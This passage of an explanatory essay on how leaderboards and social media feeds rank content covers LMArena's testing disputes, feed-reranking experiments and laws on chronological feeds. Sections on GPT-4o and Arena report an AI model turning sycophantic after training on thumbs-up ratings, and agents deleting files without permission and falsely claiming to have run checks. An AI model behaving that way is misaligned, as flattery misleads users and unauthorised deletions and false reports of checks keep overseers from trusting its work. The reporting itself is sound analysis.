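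The two sides' estimates of the effect differ widely. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests, shrinking to zero as votes arrive, but this figure covers only the gain from luck. The site's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that real differences between versions are not a problem, because benchmarks are partly meant to help companies find their best model. But the version voters like best may not be the most accurate, and a rival that enters only one version cannot pick the best of several.

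Singh and colleagues also tested this on the live site. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly pointed out that the difference was within the margin of error, but a company allowed to keep the higher score would still have gained four places for a while. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

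The other complaint was about unequal access to data. Companies can collect the questions that visitors put to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received 29.7%. They also trained a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefit on other tasks.

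LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't measure the gain on the site itself. That is a fair point about the size of the effect, but training on the questions people ask on the site would probably still help, and the weak results elsewhere are what one would expect from a model learning the test. LMArena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

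Some rules have changed since. Arena now publishes a list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 had dropped out of use but only 47 were officially listed as retired. Since September 2025 it has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in after release. But companies may still test several versions and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and strictly limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. The programmer Simon Willison thought the site's first reply had skipped the main issue, which was that companies could publish only their best result.

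### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

Leaderboard votes affect AI models indirectly, through companies that want to rank higher. Companies can also train models directly on user ratings. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, a fault known as sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew the update.

ChatGPT users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI wrote in its longer account of the incident that the update had added a reward signal based on these marks. A reward signal is a score that the model is trained to increase, and OpenAI combines several. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said the changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal".

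An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the existing signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while the thumbs-based signal gives them 4 and 9. If the new signal makes up 20% of the total score, the candid answer wins 7.2 to 5.8. At 50%, the flattering answer wins 7 to 6, and training makes the model write more answers like it, including for people who never press either button. By contrast, a social media feed that rewards flattery can only show more of the flattering posts people have already written.

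OpenAI's checks before launch had a related weakness. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but good A/B test results persuaded the company to launch it. Those tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the product. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up would do well on the first measure. Facebook's tests of changes to its ranking formula had the same flaw.

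The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change, including the use of feedback from the buttons, had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have caused the problem. No published experiment separates their effects. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

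### Training on Arena's votes

Arena itself now uses votes to train models. In October 2026 it reported that training the image generator FLUX.2-dev with 5 million of its votes and written quality criteria had raised the model to second place in Arena's ranking. Visitors' votes were used for both the training and the ranking, so the ranking can't show whether the pictures improved by any other standard.

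Another system, AutoEval, has ranked new models since July 2026 using software trained on past votes. Arena says this takes hours instead of days. The software can only predict what earlier voters would have liked, so it may repeat any preference they had for long answers. Arena found that general chatbots used as judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do.

For agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, Arena has moved further from votes. A ranking launched in June 2026 uses behaviour such as whether users download the files an agent makes or have to correct the agent. One of its scores originally gave models credit only for fixing mistakes that users had pointed out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. In September, Arena changed the score to count every turn of the conversation that it could judge.

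In October Arena added an Alignment Index, based on 90,000 sessions with 27 models. It records failures such as deleting files without permission and falsely claiming to have run checks. A voter who saw only the agent's final report would be unlikely to notice either.

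## Feed experiments: the Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Arena can compare AI models by sending them the same question, but outsiders can't test social media feeds so easily because the platform controls what its users see. Milli et al. and Epstein et al. compared X's ranking with people's wishes and values, but didn't test whether using a different feed would change people. In 2020, Meta let academics try some changes to Facebook and Instagram, which had no detectable effect on polarization. Such studies need a company's cooperation, but newer experiments change people's feeds without it.

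### Reordering a feed from outside

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what people saw on X, Facebook and Reddit. When someone opened one of these sites on a computer, the extension intercepted the posts before the page displayed them and sent the text of roughly the first 50 to the researchers' server. Software there could reorder the posts, remove some or add others. The extension then passed the new list to the page. Advertisements stayed in place, as did pictures and videos without captions, because the software could only score text.

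Sending posts through the server slowed the sites down, which might have led people to use them less. The control group's posts therefore went through the same server, which returned them unchanged, and everyone had the same half-second delay.

### The five rankers

The team held a competition for ranking algorithms that might benefit users or society. Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the project's newsletter, reported 21 entries and eight finalists. The trial tested three of the entries and two simpler rankers that the organisers chose themselves. Those two use Perspective, comment-scoring software from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped fund them.

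| Ranker | Change to the feed | Basis for choosing posts |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Reorders posts and comments | Six qualities, such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Reorders posts and comments | The same six, minus penalties for qualities such as insult and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political fifth of posts | How far a post contradicts stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans |
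| Diverse Approval | Replaces posts on political and social issues | How much average members of both parties would value a post |
| Add News | Adds news, up to 15% of a user's posts | Reliability of the outlet and similarity to posts the user has seen |

On Community Notes, bridging means that people who usually disagree have approved a note. The two Perspective rankers instead look for qualities in the text that Jigsaw associates with constructive conversation, whoever approves of it. The second one scores each item as:

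score = B − P/2 − T/2

B is the average of the six bridging qualities. P is the average of fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined score for scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. T is the average of toxicity, identity attack, insult and threat.

Suppose a commenter tells a moving story about a hospital bill and then rages at the other party's voters. The comment has B at 0.6, P at 0.6 and T at 0.4, while a dry but polite reply has B at 0.3, P at 0.1 and T at 0. Uprank Bridging uses only B, so it ranks the comment first. With the penalties, the comment scores 0.1 and the reply 0.25, so the reply ranks first.

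Diverse Approval selected posts by predicted cross-party approval. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each post. A post needed at least 3 from both, so one with scores of 5 and 2 was excluded. Among the posts that qualified, the lower of the two scores determined how readily the software chose each one.

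Challenging Stereotypes used the larger GPT-4o to find ideologically surprising posts, such as one reporting that Texas produces more solar energy than California. It discarded posts that seemed too frivolous, conspiratorial, pessimistic or partisan. It also looked for posts in which a source the user usually agrees with takes a position the user doesn't share.

Add News used posts from 95 outlets that both NewsGuard and Ad Fontes rate as reliable. Half the posts came from moderate outlets, and a quarter each came from left- and right-leaning ones.

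### What changed

The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through the US presidential election, and the analysis covers 9,386 people. The software randomly assigned about 2,700 of them to the control group and 1,300 to 1,450 to each of the other groups. The two Perspective rankers started on September 6. The other three started a month later on X and Reddit, and on October 21 on Facebook. Participants answered surveys when they joined, just before the election and just before the inauguration in January.

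The surveys measured affective polarization by how warmly people felt towards each party's voters, from 0 to 100, and how comfortable they were having friends from each party. The table shows changes relative to the control group. Polarization and experiences are in standard deviations, and the last three columns are in minutes a day. A dagger marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

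| Ranker | Polarization | Reported experiences | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | −0.22† | +0.48† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | −0.14 | +0.36† |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51† |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | −0.04 | +0.19 |
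| All five pooled | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | −0.20† | +0.32† |

Polarization fell slightly under every ranker, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the trial was too small to show which ranker works best. Pooled across rankers, the gap between people's warmth towards their own side and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 points. Roughly half of the change in the polarization index came from people feeling cooler towards their own party.

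Participants used the three sites on their computers for only about eight and a half minutes a day, so a change of a fraction of a minute is noticeable. In the pooled results, they spent about 7% less time on Facebook, 11% less on Reddit and 11% more on X. A company that tunes its feed for engagement would expect to lose some engagement when outsiders rearrange it, but the team can't explain why time on X rose.

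However, the pooled times may not describe all five rankers, because they almost exactly match the combined figures for the two Perspective rankers. This is probably because the statistical model compares people only with others at the same stage of the trial on the same date, and most of the control group started on the same date as the people assigned to those two rankers. A simple average of the five separate results gives smaller changes: 0.29 minutes less on Facebook, 0.12 less on Reddit and 0.13 more on X. Diverse Approval cut time on X by about 17%.

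People also reported slightly worse experiences on questions such as whether they had learned something useful or seen content that was bad for the world. Most of this effect came from two rankers, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. News is often depressing, and a post that contradicts someone's assumptions can be unpleasant to read. Both rankers also added posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow.

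No group scored better on news knowledge, even with news added to the feed. In each survey, participants saw five recent political headlines, some altered to be false, and judged which were true. This was a crude test, and Add News matched its stories to each person's interests, so it may never have shown them the stories in the survey. Still, the result doesn't support the hope that putting reliable news in a feed makes people better informed.

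The trial found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

### A small effect and many dropouts

American affective polarization has risen by about 0.6 points a year over four decades, so Stray and colleagues equate a fall of 1.5 points with reversing two and a half years of that rise. This makes the effect sound larger than it is, because the yearly rise is also small. The average gap was about 40 points, and the rankers narrowed it by less than 4%. The 1.5-point fall is also not statistically significant at the 5% level; only the effect on the full index is. If polarization follows a bell curve, a random person with an altered feed would be less polarized than one in the control group about 50.8% of the time.

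The team had registered ten main outcomes in advance. Testing ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level gives a 40% chance of at least one false positive. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it here to 0.5%. The finding of worse experiences meets this stricter threshold, but the fall in polarization, with a p-value of roughly 2%, doesn't. The correction may be too harsh for polarization, which was a central question from the start, but a company still shouldn't treat the benefit as established while dismissing the harm as noise.

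Many people dropped out. More than 250,000 began the screening survey, about 17,000 installed the extension, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week. Only 3,739 completed the final survey, whereas the registered plan, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), had allowed for up to 12,000. People with altered feeds were no more likely to stop answering than the control group, so dropout probably didn't create the effect. But those who remained may be unusual, since they kept research software on their computers for months in return for two payments of $5. About 62% of the sample leaned Democratic.

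The extension also couldn't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. Many participants therefore saw their normal feed for much of the day, which probably weakened the effect.

Pooling the rankers was part of the registered plan. The pooled result shows whether changes of this general kind can reduce polarization, but a platform has to choose a particular one. The result may also depend on the site. Among people who hadn't used X in the two weeks before their feeds changed, polarization fell by only 0.015 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. But that group was smaller, so the estimate is less precise, and leaving out only the heavier users of X made no difference.

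A trial on scattered individuals can't show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own account, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, expects a larger effect, because less polarized people share less polarizing material, and politicians and journalists would adapt their posts to the new ranking. Political parties told Facebook that its 2018 formula had made their posts more negative, which gives some support to the idea that posts would adapt. But people who post could also learn to add a compassionate phrase to an attack because the classifier rewards it. They had no reason to try this in the trial, which changed the ranking for only a few thousand readers.

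Members of the team are now building GreenEarth, a project to offer such feeds on Bluesky. This will show whether people want them, but it won't measure their effects as cleanly, because people who choose a calmer feed probably differ from those who don't.

### Fewer hostile posts on X and Bluesky

An earlier trial targeted hostile posts more directly. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), a study that *Science* published in 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension on the For You feeds of 1,256 American X users. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these features made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

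After three days of normal feeds, the extension changed some people's feeds for a week. In one experiment it pushed these posts far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91%. In the other it added more of them, which raised exposure by 23%. Compared with their control groups, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 points warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt 2.48 points colder. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.15 to 4.06 points and 0.17 to 4.79 points, so either effect could be very small. Chance is a less likely explanation because opposite changes to the feed produced opposite results.

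Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with these 2.11 and suggest that the finding may be replicable. But Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party, whereas the 1.5 points also include cooler feelings towards one's own. Stray and colleagues' larger trial found no statistically significant change in warmth towards the other party alone. The two studies agree more closely on the direction of the effect than on its size.

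In surveys placed inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness, out of 100. These differences were gone in the survey after the experiment. Time on X, reposts and likes didn't change significantly, but the sample was too small to rule out modest declines.

On Bluesky, researchers can run their own feeds without an extension. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment led by William Brady, in which 2,000 American partisans used one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement and one was chronological. The third, called "diversified extremity", demoted toxic posts and people who post constantly, and promoted constructive posts.

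After the election, the engagement feed showed people nearly 80% more moral outrage than the chronological feed. It also showed them 57.3% more political posts, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). People with the engagement feed came to think that others in their network disliked the other party more, but they didn't post, like or share differently. People with the diversified feed saw less outrage than those with the engagement feed and enjoyed Bluesky more after the election.

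The diversified feed did not significantly change partisan animosity, according to an online summary of the team's *Nature* paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. The summary also reports that 5% of participants accounted for 75% of all engagement with toxic posts, so here too, ranking by total engagement would favour the tastes of a few very active users. Bluesky's users lean left, so a more evenly divided public might react differently.

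### Agreement and accuracy

According to Northwestern University, the diversified feed gave people a more accurate idea of how appropriate others found toxic posts. However, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no gain in knowledge of the news. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen tested accuracy directly in an artificial feed in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2024), and published a fuller version in 2026. First, 500 Americans voted on 72 short posts arguing for or against six claims. Another 1,000 people then gave their opinion on each claim, read three posts about it and gave their opinion again. Three of the claims were forecasts that later proved true or false, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

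Each participant saw posts chosen by one of five rules:

- random choice
- the most upvotes and downvotes combined
- the most upvotes from the participant's own political side
- the most even balance of upvotes from liberals and conservatives
- the most upvotes from the other side plus "passes" (neither up nor down) from the participant's own

The fourth rule is a simple form of bridging. Burton and colleagues call the last one intelligence-based ranking, because it looks for arguments that one side values and the other neglects.

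They measured agreement and accuracy separately, since a group can agree on something false. Suppose the true answer is yes, scored as 100, and two people put its probability at 40 and 80. Their average is 60, so the group's squared error is (100 − 60)², or 1,600. If both move to 50, they agree completely, but the error rises to 2,500. The feed would look successful if only agreement were measured, even though the group is now further from the truth.

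Ranking posts by their popularity with people's own side left people with more polarized and less accurate beliefs than any other ranking rule tested. *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, the University of Copenhagen's account of the study, reports that participants nevertheless rated this feed as more insightful. Platforms that use surveys to correct engagement-based ranking could therefore reward the feed that misleads people most if they ask whether a post was insightful.

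Bridging increased agreement on some topics, and intelligence-based ranking improved accuracy on some, but the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) notes that neither was best in every case. Three forecasts are too few to show that a rule favours truth in general. The rule that did worst only roughly imitates a commercial feed, since it shows every liberal the same liberal favourites and every conservative the same conservative ones.

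### Language models as scorers

Before large language models, an engineer who wanted a feed to rank compassionate posts higher usually needed thousands of labelled examples, or answers from users. A language model can now score a post from a written description of the quality, before anyone has liked the post and without the behavioural records that X and Facebook keep private. This allowed outsiders to build rankers for almost any objective they could describe.

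Because the system had only half a second to respond, the trial used smaller classifiers to sort the posts in a person's feed. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored the stock of replacement posts in advance.

The scores contain errors that are easy to miss. Jigsaw trained its classifiers on 11,973 comments rated by people. Its reasoning classifier scores a comment that shows reasoning above one that doesn't 87% of the time. Its "nuance" classifier reached 88%, but the team removed it after finding that it mostly responded to the length of comments. Voters on Chatbot Arena also tend to favour long answers. The team also dropped the scores for profanity and flirtation because they had flagged too many constructive comments.

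The team never systematically checked GPT-4o-mini's estimates of what average Democrats and Republicans would value. Diverse Approval had the smallest effect on polarization of the five, possibly because posts that both sides value do little to reduce hostility, or because the model's estimates were wrong. Asking a sample of real Democrats and Republicans to rate the same posts would help show which explanation is right.

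Piccardi and colleagues had better evidence for their scorer, which matched trained human raters about as well as the raters matched each other. That makes it a good substitute for those raters, but it would also reproduce any bias they share. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes about sarcasm or context, but people would still have to decide which posts should rank lower and write the models' instructions accordingly.

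### Who decides what a better feed is

Ranking posts to reduce polarization is a political choice. Anger at the other party may be justified, and people who want radical change may see calm as a way of protecting existing arrangements. The formula for the second Perspective ranker deducts points for moral outrage whether or not the outrage is deserved. One of the eight features Piccardi and colleagues looked for is opposition to cooperation between the parties, which might be reasonable for a voter who thinks the other party is doing serious harm. They found a similar effect for Democrats and Republicans, but a ranking can affect both parties equally and still favour moderates over radicals.

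Stray and colleagues accept that algorithms designed to shift attitudes raise serious ethical and political questions. They respond that disagreement is a normal part of democracy, and that they want to make conflict constructive rather than eliminate it or enforce consensus. Their polarization index doesn't fully capture that aim, because it also falls when people feel less warmly towards their own party, which need not make any argument more constructive. Empathy and support for violence are closer to that aim, and neither changed. Stray and colleagues also acknowledge that some scholars find little evidence that affective polarization leads to political violence or weaker support for democracy.

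Brady answers differently. He told Kellogg Insight that his team makes no claims about "what is good or bad" and only reduces the influence of extreme users. But Northwestern University describes an algorithm that also demotes toxic posts and promotes constructive dialogue, which requires judging content.

A better reply is that ranking by engagement is also a choice, and users never made it. A policy brief from Harvard's Ash Center proposes letting the people affected decide what feeds should reward. It also argues that bridging should be the default, although the public might well choose something else.

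People could instead choose their own feeds. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 400 people described the Bluesky feed they wanted. An AI interviewer then asked some of them what the feed was for and about kinds of post they hadn't considered. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed built from the interview and 29% preferred the one built from their first description. People who revised their descriptions without an interviewer were almost evenly split between the original and revised feeds. Good questions evidently help people say what they want, but some will want a feed that makes them despise the other party, and that affects their neighbours too.

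## Laws on engagement ranking and the evidence on chronological feeds

Most new laws on online feeds either let users switch off personalised ranking or switch it off for children. Many supporters of these laws expect people to be better off with a chronological feed, and experiments on Twitter, Facebook, Instagram and X have tested that expectation.

### Australia's choice of default feed

In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Albanese, and communications minister, Wells, announced in *My feed, My Way* that platforms would have to ask new and existing users to choose their default feed. Users over 16 could keep personalised recommendations or see posts from the friends and creators they follow. A feed would become chronological only if the user asked for it, although *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) described the plan as a switch to chronological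 defaults.

A stricter version would have let platforms personalise a feed only after the user agreed. Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* reports that the Greens, a minor party, wanted this, and Pearlman's (2026) *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* reports that most experts preferred it too. The choice of default could make a large difference, since far more people left like counts hidden when Meta made that the default than chose to hide them. A prompt that everyone has to answer probably has an effect somewhere between those of the two defaults.

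Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on November 25, 2026, by 97 votes to 43 in the lower house and 36 to 23 in the Senate, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The main duty takes effect after a year. *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026) reports that platforms must offer an off switch and keep it easy to find. However, GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) notes that the details depend on rules the minister has yet to make.

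The effect of the choice will depend on those rules. Many apps already have a tab for followed accounts but return to recommendations each time someone opens them, so a lasting default would differ from what they offer now. The government's description covers whose posts appear but not their order. The Nightly's *Social media laws* reports that the order would be chronological. If the final rules don't require this, a platform could sort friends' posts by how many comments it expects them to get and still offer a feed of followed accounts.

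The September draft of the Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) goes further for children. It would require social media services to switch off features with "negative behavioural impacts" for under-16s, and it automatically counts every recommender feature as one. The draft defines a recommender feature as the ability to select and display material using any information the service has associated with a user's account. Read literally, this could include a plain chronological feed, because the list of accounts someone follows is information associated with their account. It would also include a feed that used someone's survey answers to show them more of what they had found worthwhile.

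Adults get much less protection from ranking. In an analysis for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), legal researcher Michael Davis notes that the draft created no duty to protect adults from harmful design features. Their main remedy was the opt-out tool.

A company that breaches its duty faces a fine of up to A$109.2 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A deal with the Greens also gave individuals the right to sue platforms.

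### The European Union's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. Article 27 requires a platform to explain in its terms and conditions which factors matter most in its recommendations, and why. A company can comply by describing the factors in words, so X's published weights go well beyond what the law requires.

Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. The article doesn't specify how the alternative should rank content. TikTok responded in 2023 with a feed of videos popular where the user lives and around the world, so people who turned off personalised engagement ranking got a popularity ranking instead.

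In October 2025 the digital rights group Bits of Freedom won a preliminary order in an Amsterdam court requiring Meta to preserve users' choice of a non-personalised feed. Facebook and Instagram had been switching those users back to the personalised feed. Australia's plan for a default feed addresses the same problem.

Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act require the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks their systems create, including risks to elections, fundamental rights, public health and children. The European Commission has used these provisions against designs that encourage compulsive use. In 2024 TikTok agreed to withdraw a programme that gave people points for watching videos. In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations breached the act. TikTok rejected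 the finding and has the right to respond before the Commission makes a final decision. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

### Limits for minors and lawsuits in the United States

New York's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024 bars platforms from giving under-18s an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The term covers feeds that select or order posts using information about the user or their device, with exceptions for posts from accounts the user follows. The act takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. Her office published draft rules in September 2025.

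California adopted a similar law, SB 976, in 2024. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged it on free-speech grounds. In September 2025 a federal appeals court left most of the law in place but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. Until January 1, 2027, the limits on feeds apply only to users a company knows are minors. After that, the law requires companies to take reasonable steps to find out who is a minor.

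Both states let parents restore the personalised feed, but Australia's draft did not. People Before Profit's *Online Safety (Recommender Algorithms) Bill 2025 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes an Irish bill that would ban recommender algorithms on video-sharing services for anyone under 18 or of unknown age. Adults would get recommendations based on profiling only if they opted in.

In the United States, a 1996 law known as Section 230 generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, so people who say a site harmed them have sued over its design instead. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their services, in a case about a young woman's compulsive use of them as a child.

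*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after trying a dangerous challenge that TikTok had recommended to her. A federal appeals court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech and that Section 230 did not protect the company from claims based on them. Rulings like these give companies a reason to avoid certain harms, but juries that award damages don't say how the companies should have ranked posts.

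### Few laws name a better objective

The Australian government's reasons for acting do concern what platforms optimise for. According to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), the review behind the law expected a duty of care to counteract companies' commercial incentives to maximise engagement and make them put users' safety first. A platform can use safety instead of engagement to decide what to do with content that promotes eating disorders, but most of what a feed does is order harmless posts, and safety gives no basis for ranking one above another.

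Few of the other laws fill this gap. New York and California restrict the data that a ranking may use, and Article 38 requires an alternative without specifying its purpose. Articles 34 and 35 come closest to naming public goals, but only as risks to reduce. A platform could reduce the risk to elections by showing people better political information or less political content. Facebook's demotion of "sensitive" topics shows how the second method can go wrong. UTS doubts that Australia's narrower definition of safety would cover even risks to democracy.

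The Australian draft required written risk assessments every year and before any change that could create new risks, and it let the regulator choose the "standards, benchmarks or other metrics" for them. The regulator could use that power to require, for example, surveys of whether users found posts worth their time. But if fines depended on the answers, companies would have a strong reason to raise the scores without improving the feed, as Goodhart's law predicts.

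### Chronological feeds on Twitter, Facebook and Instagram

Starting in 2016, Twitter kept a random group of users on a chronological feed for years, while almost everyone else received a ranked one. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis in which the chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. The share of those posts that Twitter classed as "marginally abusive" was about 8% higher.

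Meta ran shorter experiments with outside academics, which Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part. For three months around the 2020 US election, Meta gave a random part of each group a mostly chronological feed and left the others with the usual ranking.

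The table shows how the chronological groups differed from the groups with ranked feeds. The last column is the product of the two changes. For Facebook and Instagram, it is based on the assumption that people who spent less time saw proportionally fewer posts.

| Platform | Use | Share of low-quality posts | Estimated number of such posts seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 38% fewer posts seen | 8% higher (marginally abusive) | 33% lower |
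| Facebook | 20% less time | 70% higher (untrustworthy sources) | 36% higher |
| Instagram | 10% less time | 20% higher (untrustworthy sources) | 8% higher |

On Twitter, people therefore saw a slightly worse mix of posts with the chronological feed, but fewer bad posts overall. On Facebook, the mix got worse and the number of bad posts rose. But the chronological feed reduced uncivil posts there, so even on a single site, whether it improves quality depends on what counts as low quality.

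Guess and colleagues detected no significant change in affective polarization, political knowledge or views on issues. This fits the experience of platform staff at the 2023 workshop, who said that ranking changes seldom affect attitudes enough for a typical experiment to measure. The result doesn't rule out political influence from feeds, because participants had years of other experience and still got information from television, friends and other apps. Some people with a chronological Instagram feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead, and a law that covered every platform would leave them fewer alternatives.

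The fall in use also takes time to appear. Cunningham and colleagues report that in an earlier Facebook test of a semi-chronological feed, time spent had dropped by only 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. Platforms cite such declines as evidence against people's stated preference for unranked feeds. Hutchinson asks whether less scrolling would be a bad thing, which can't be judged from time spent alone. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a shorter visit can be worth either more or less to the user.

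### Why both feeds contained quality filters

The ranked feeds in these experiments combined engagement predictions with penalties for clickbait, misinformation and other low-quality posts. A chronological feed drops both, because a post's position depends only on its age. The experiments therefore didn't compare pure engagement ranking with pure chronology.

Cunningham and colleagues explain that the chronological feeds typically kept some content-quality filters and rules to stop one kind of post from filling the screen, so they weren't purely chronological. Platforms have a reason to keep such rules, since an unfiltered feed would give the most space to whoever posts most often, including spammers.

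In the Facebook experiment, switching to a chronological feed removed both the engagement predictions and the quality penalties, and posts from untrustworthy sources rose from about 2.6% of what people saw to about 4.4%. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because nobody received a feed ranked by engagement alone. Suppose such a feed would have contained 6% untrustworthy posts. Removing the penalties would then have raised the share from 2.6% to 6%, and removing the predictions would have lowered it to 4.4%. If the feed would have contained only 3%, the predictions themselves would have been keeping untrustworthy sources out, and removing them would have raised the share from 3% to 4.4%.

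Meta had also taken emergency measures around the election to limit misinformation, so its ranked feed may have contained less misinformation than usual. Critics of the study raised this point in *Science* in 2024.

Platforms can combine chronological order with quality control, and the laws mostly allow it. A spam or clickbait score is the same whoever views the post, so a platform can use it without profiling anyone. An opt-out feed could hide the posts with the worst scores and show the rest by date. Companies may not put effort into a feed that people use less, though, and none of the laws requires them to make it as good as the default.

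Like the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, these experiments changed too few feeds to affect what people post. If a whole country switched to chronological feeds, authors might post more often to stay near the top, and people who follow many busy accounts would probably miss more of their friends' posts.

### The political effects of X's feed

An experiment on X found a political effect that Meta's had not. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 5,000 active American users to X's ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. They used X's own settings, so they didn't need the company's help. Because they knew which feed each person had used before, they could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

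People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more and became more conservative on several current issues. They were about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, and about 7 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, favourably. They also became more critical of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarization or which party people identified with.

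The accounts people followed help explain the difference. The ranked feed showed more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news outlets, and people who received it began to follow conservative activists. They still followed those accounts after turning the algorithm off, so it continued to affect what their chronological feed showed. This could also explain part of Meta's result, since its participants had generally used ranked feeds for years before it turned the ranking off.

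Under a law like Australia's, the opt-out may therefore matter more to a new user than to an existing one, because someone who has used X for five years keeps a list of followed accounts that the algorithm helped to build. A new user who chooses the followed-accounts feed on the first day builds their list without the algorithm's suggestions. A platform could ask people who switch to review the accounts they follow, although no experiment has shown whether that would help.

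The effect of switching the algorithm on was measured in people who had been using the chronological feed, a minority who may differ from other users. The experiment also predates X's rebuilt ranking system and covers one platform in one country. Still, it is the most direct evidence that a commercial feed can change political opinions. It also suggests that turning ranking on may have changed opinions even when a study finds no effect from turning it off.

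### Who should choose what a feed rewards

In the United States, companies can claim a right to arrange posts as they like. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's majority treated a platform that curates posts according to its own content standards as engaging in expression, much like a newspaper editor. It left open whether the same applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. This gives companies an incentive to favour accuracy or civility as well as engagement, because a feed that reflects a judgement about what people should read may have a stronger claim to protection than one that maximises engagement without regard to content.

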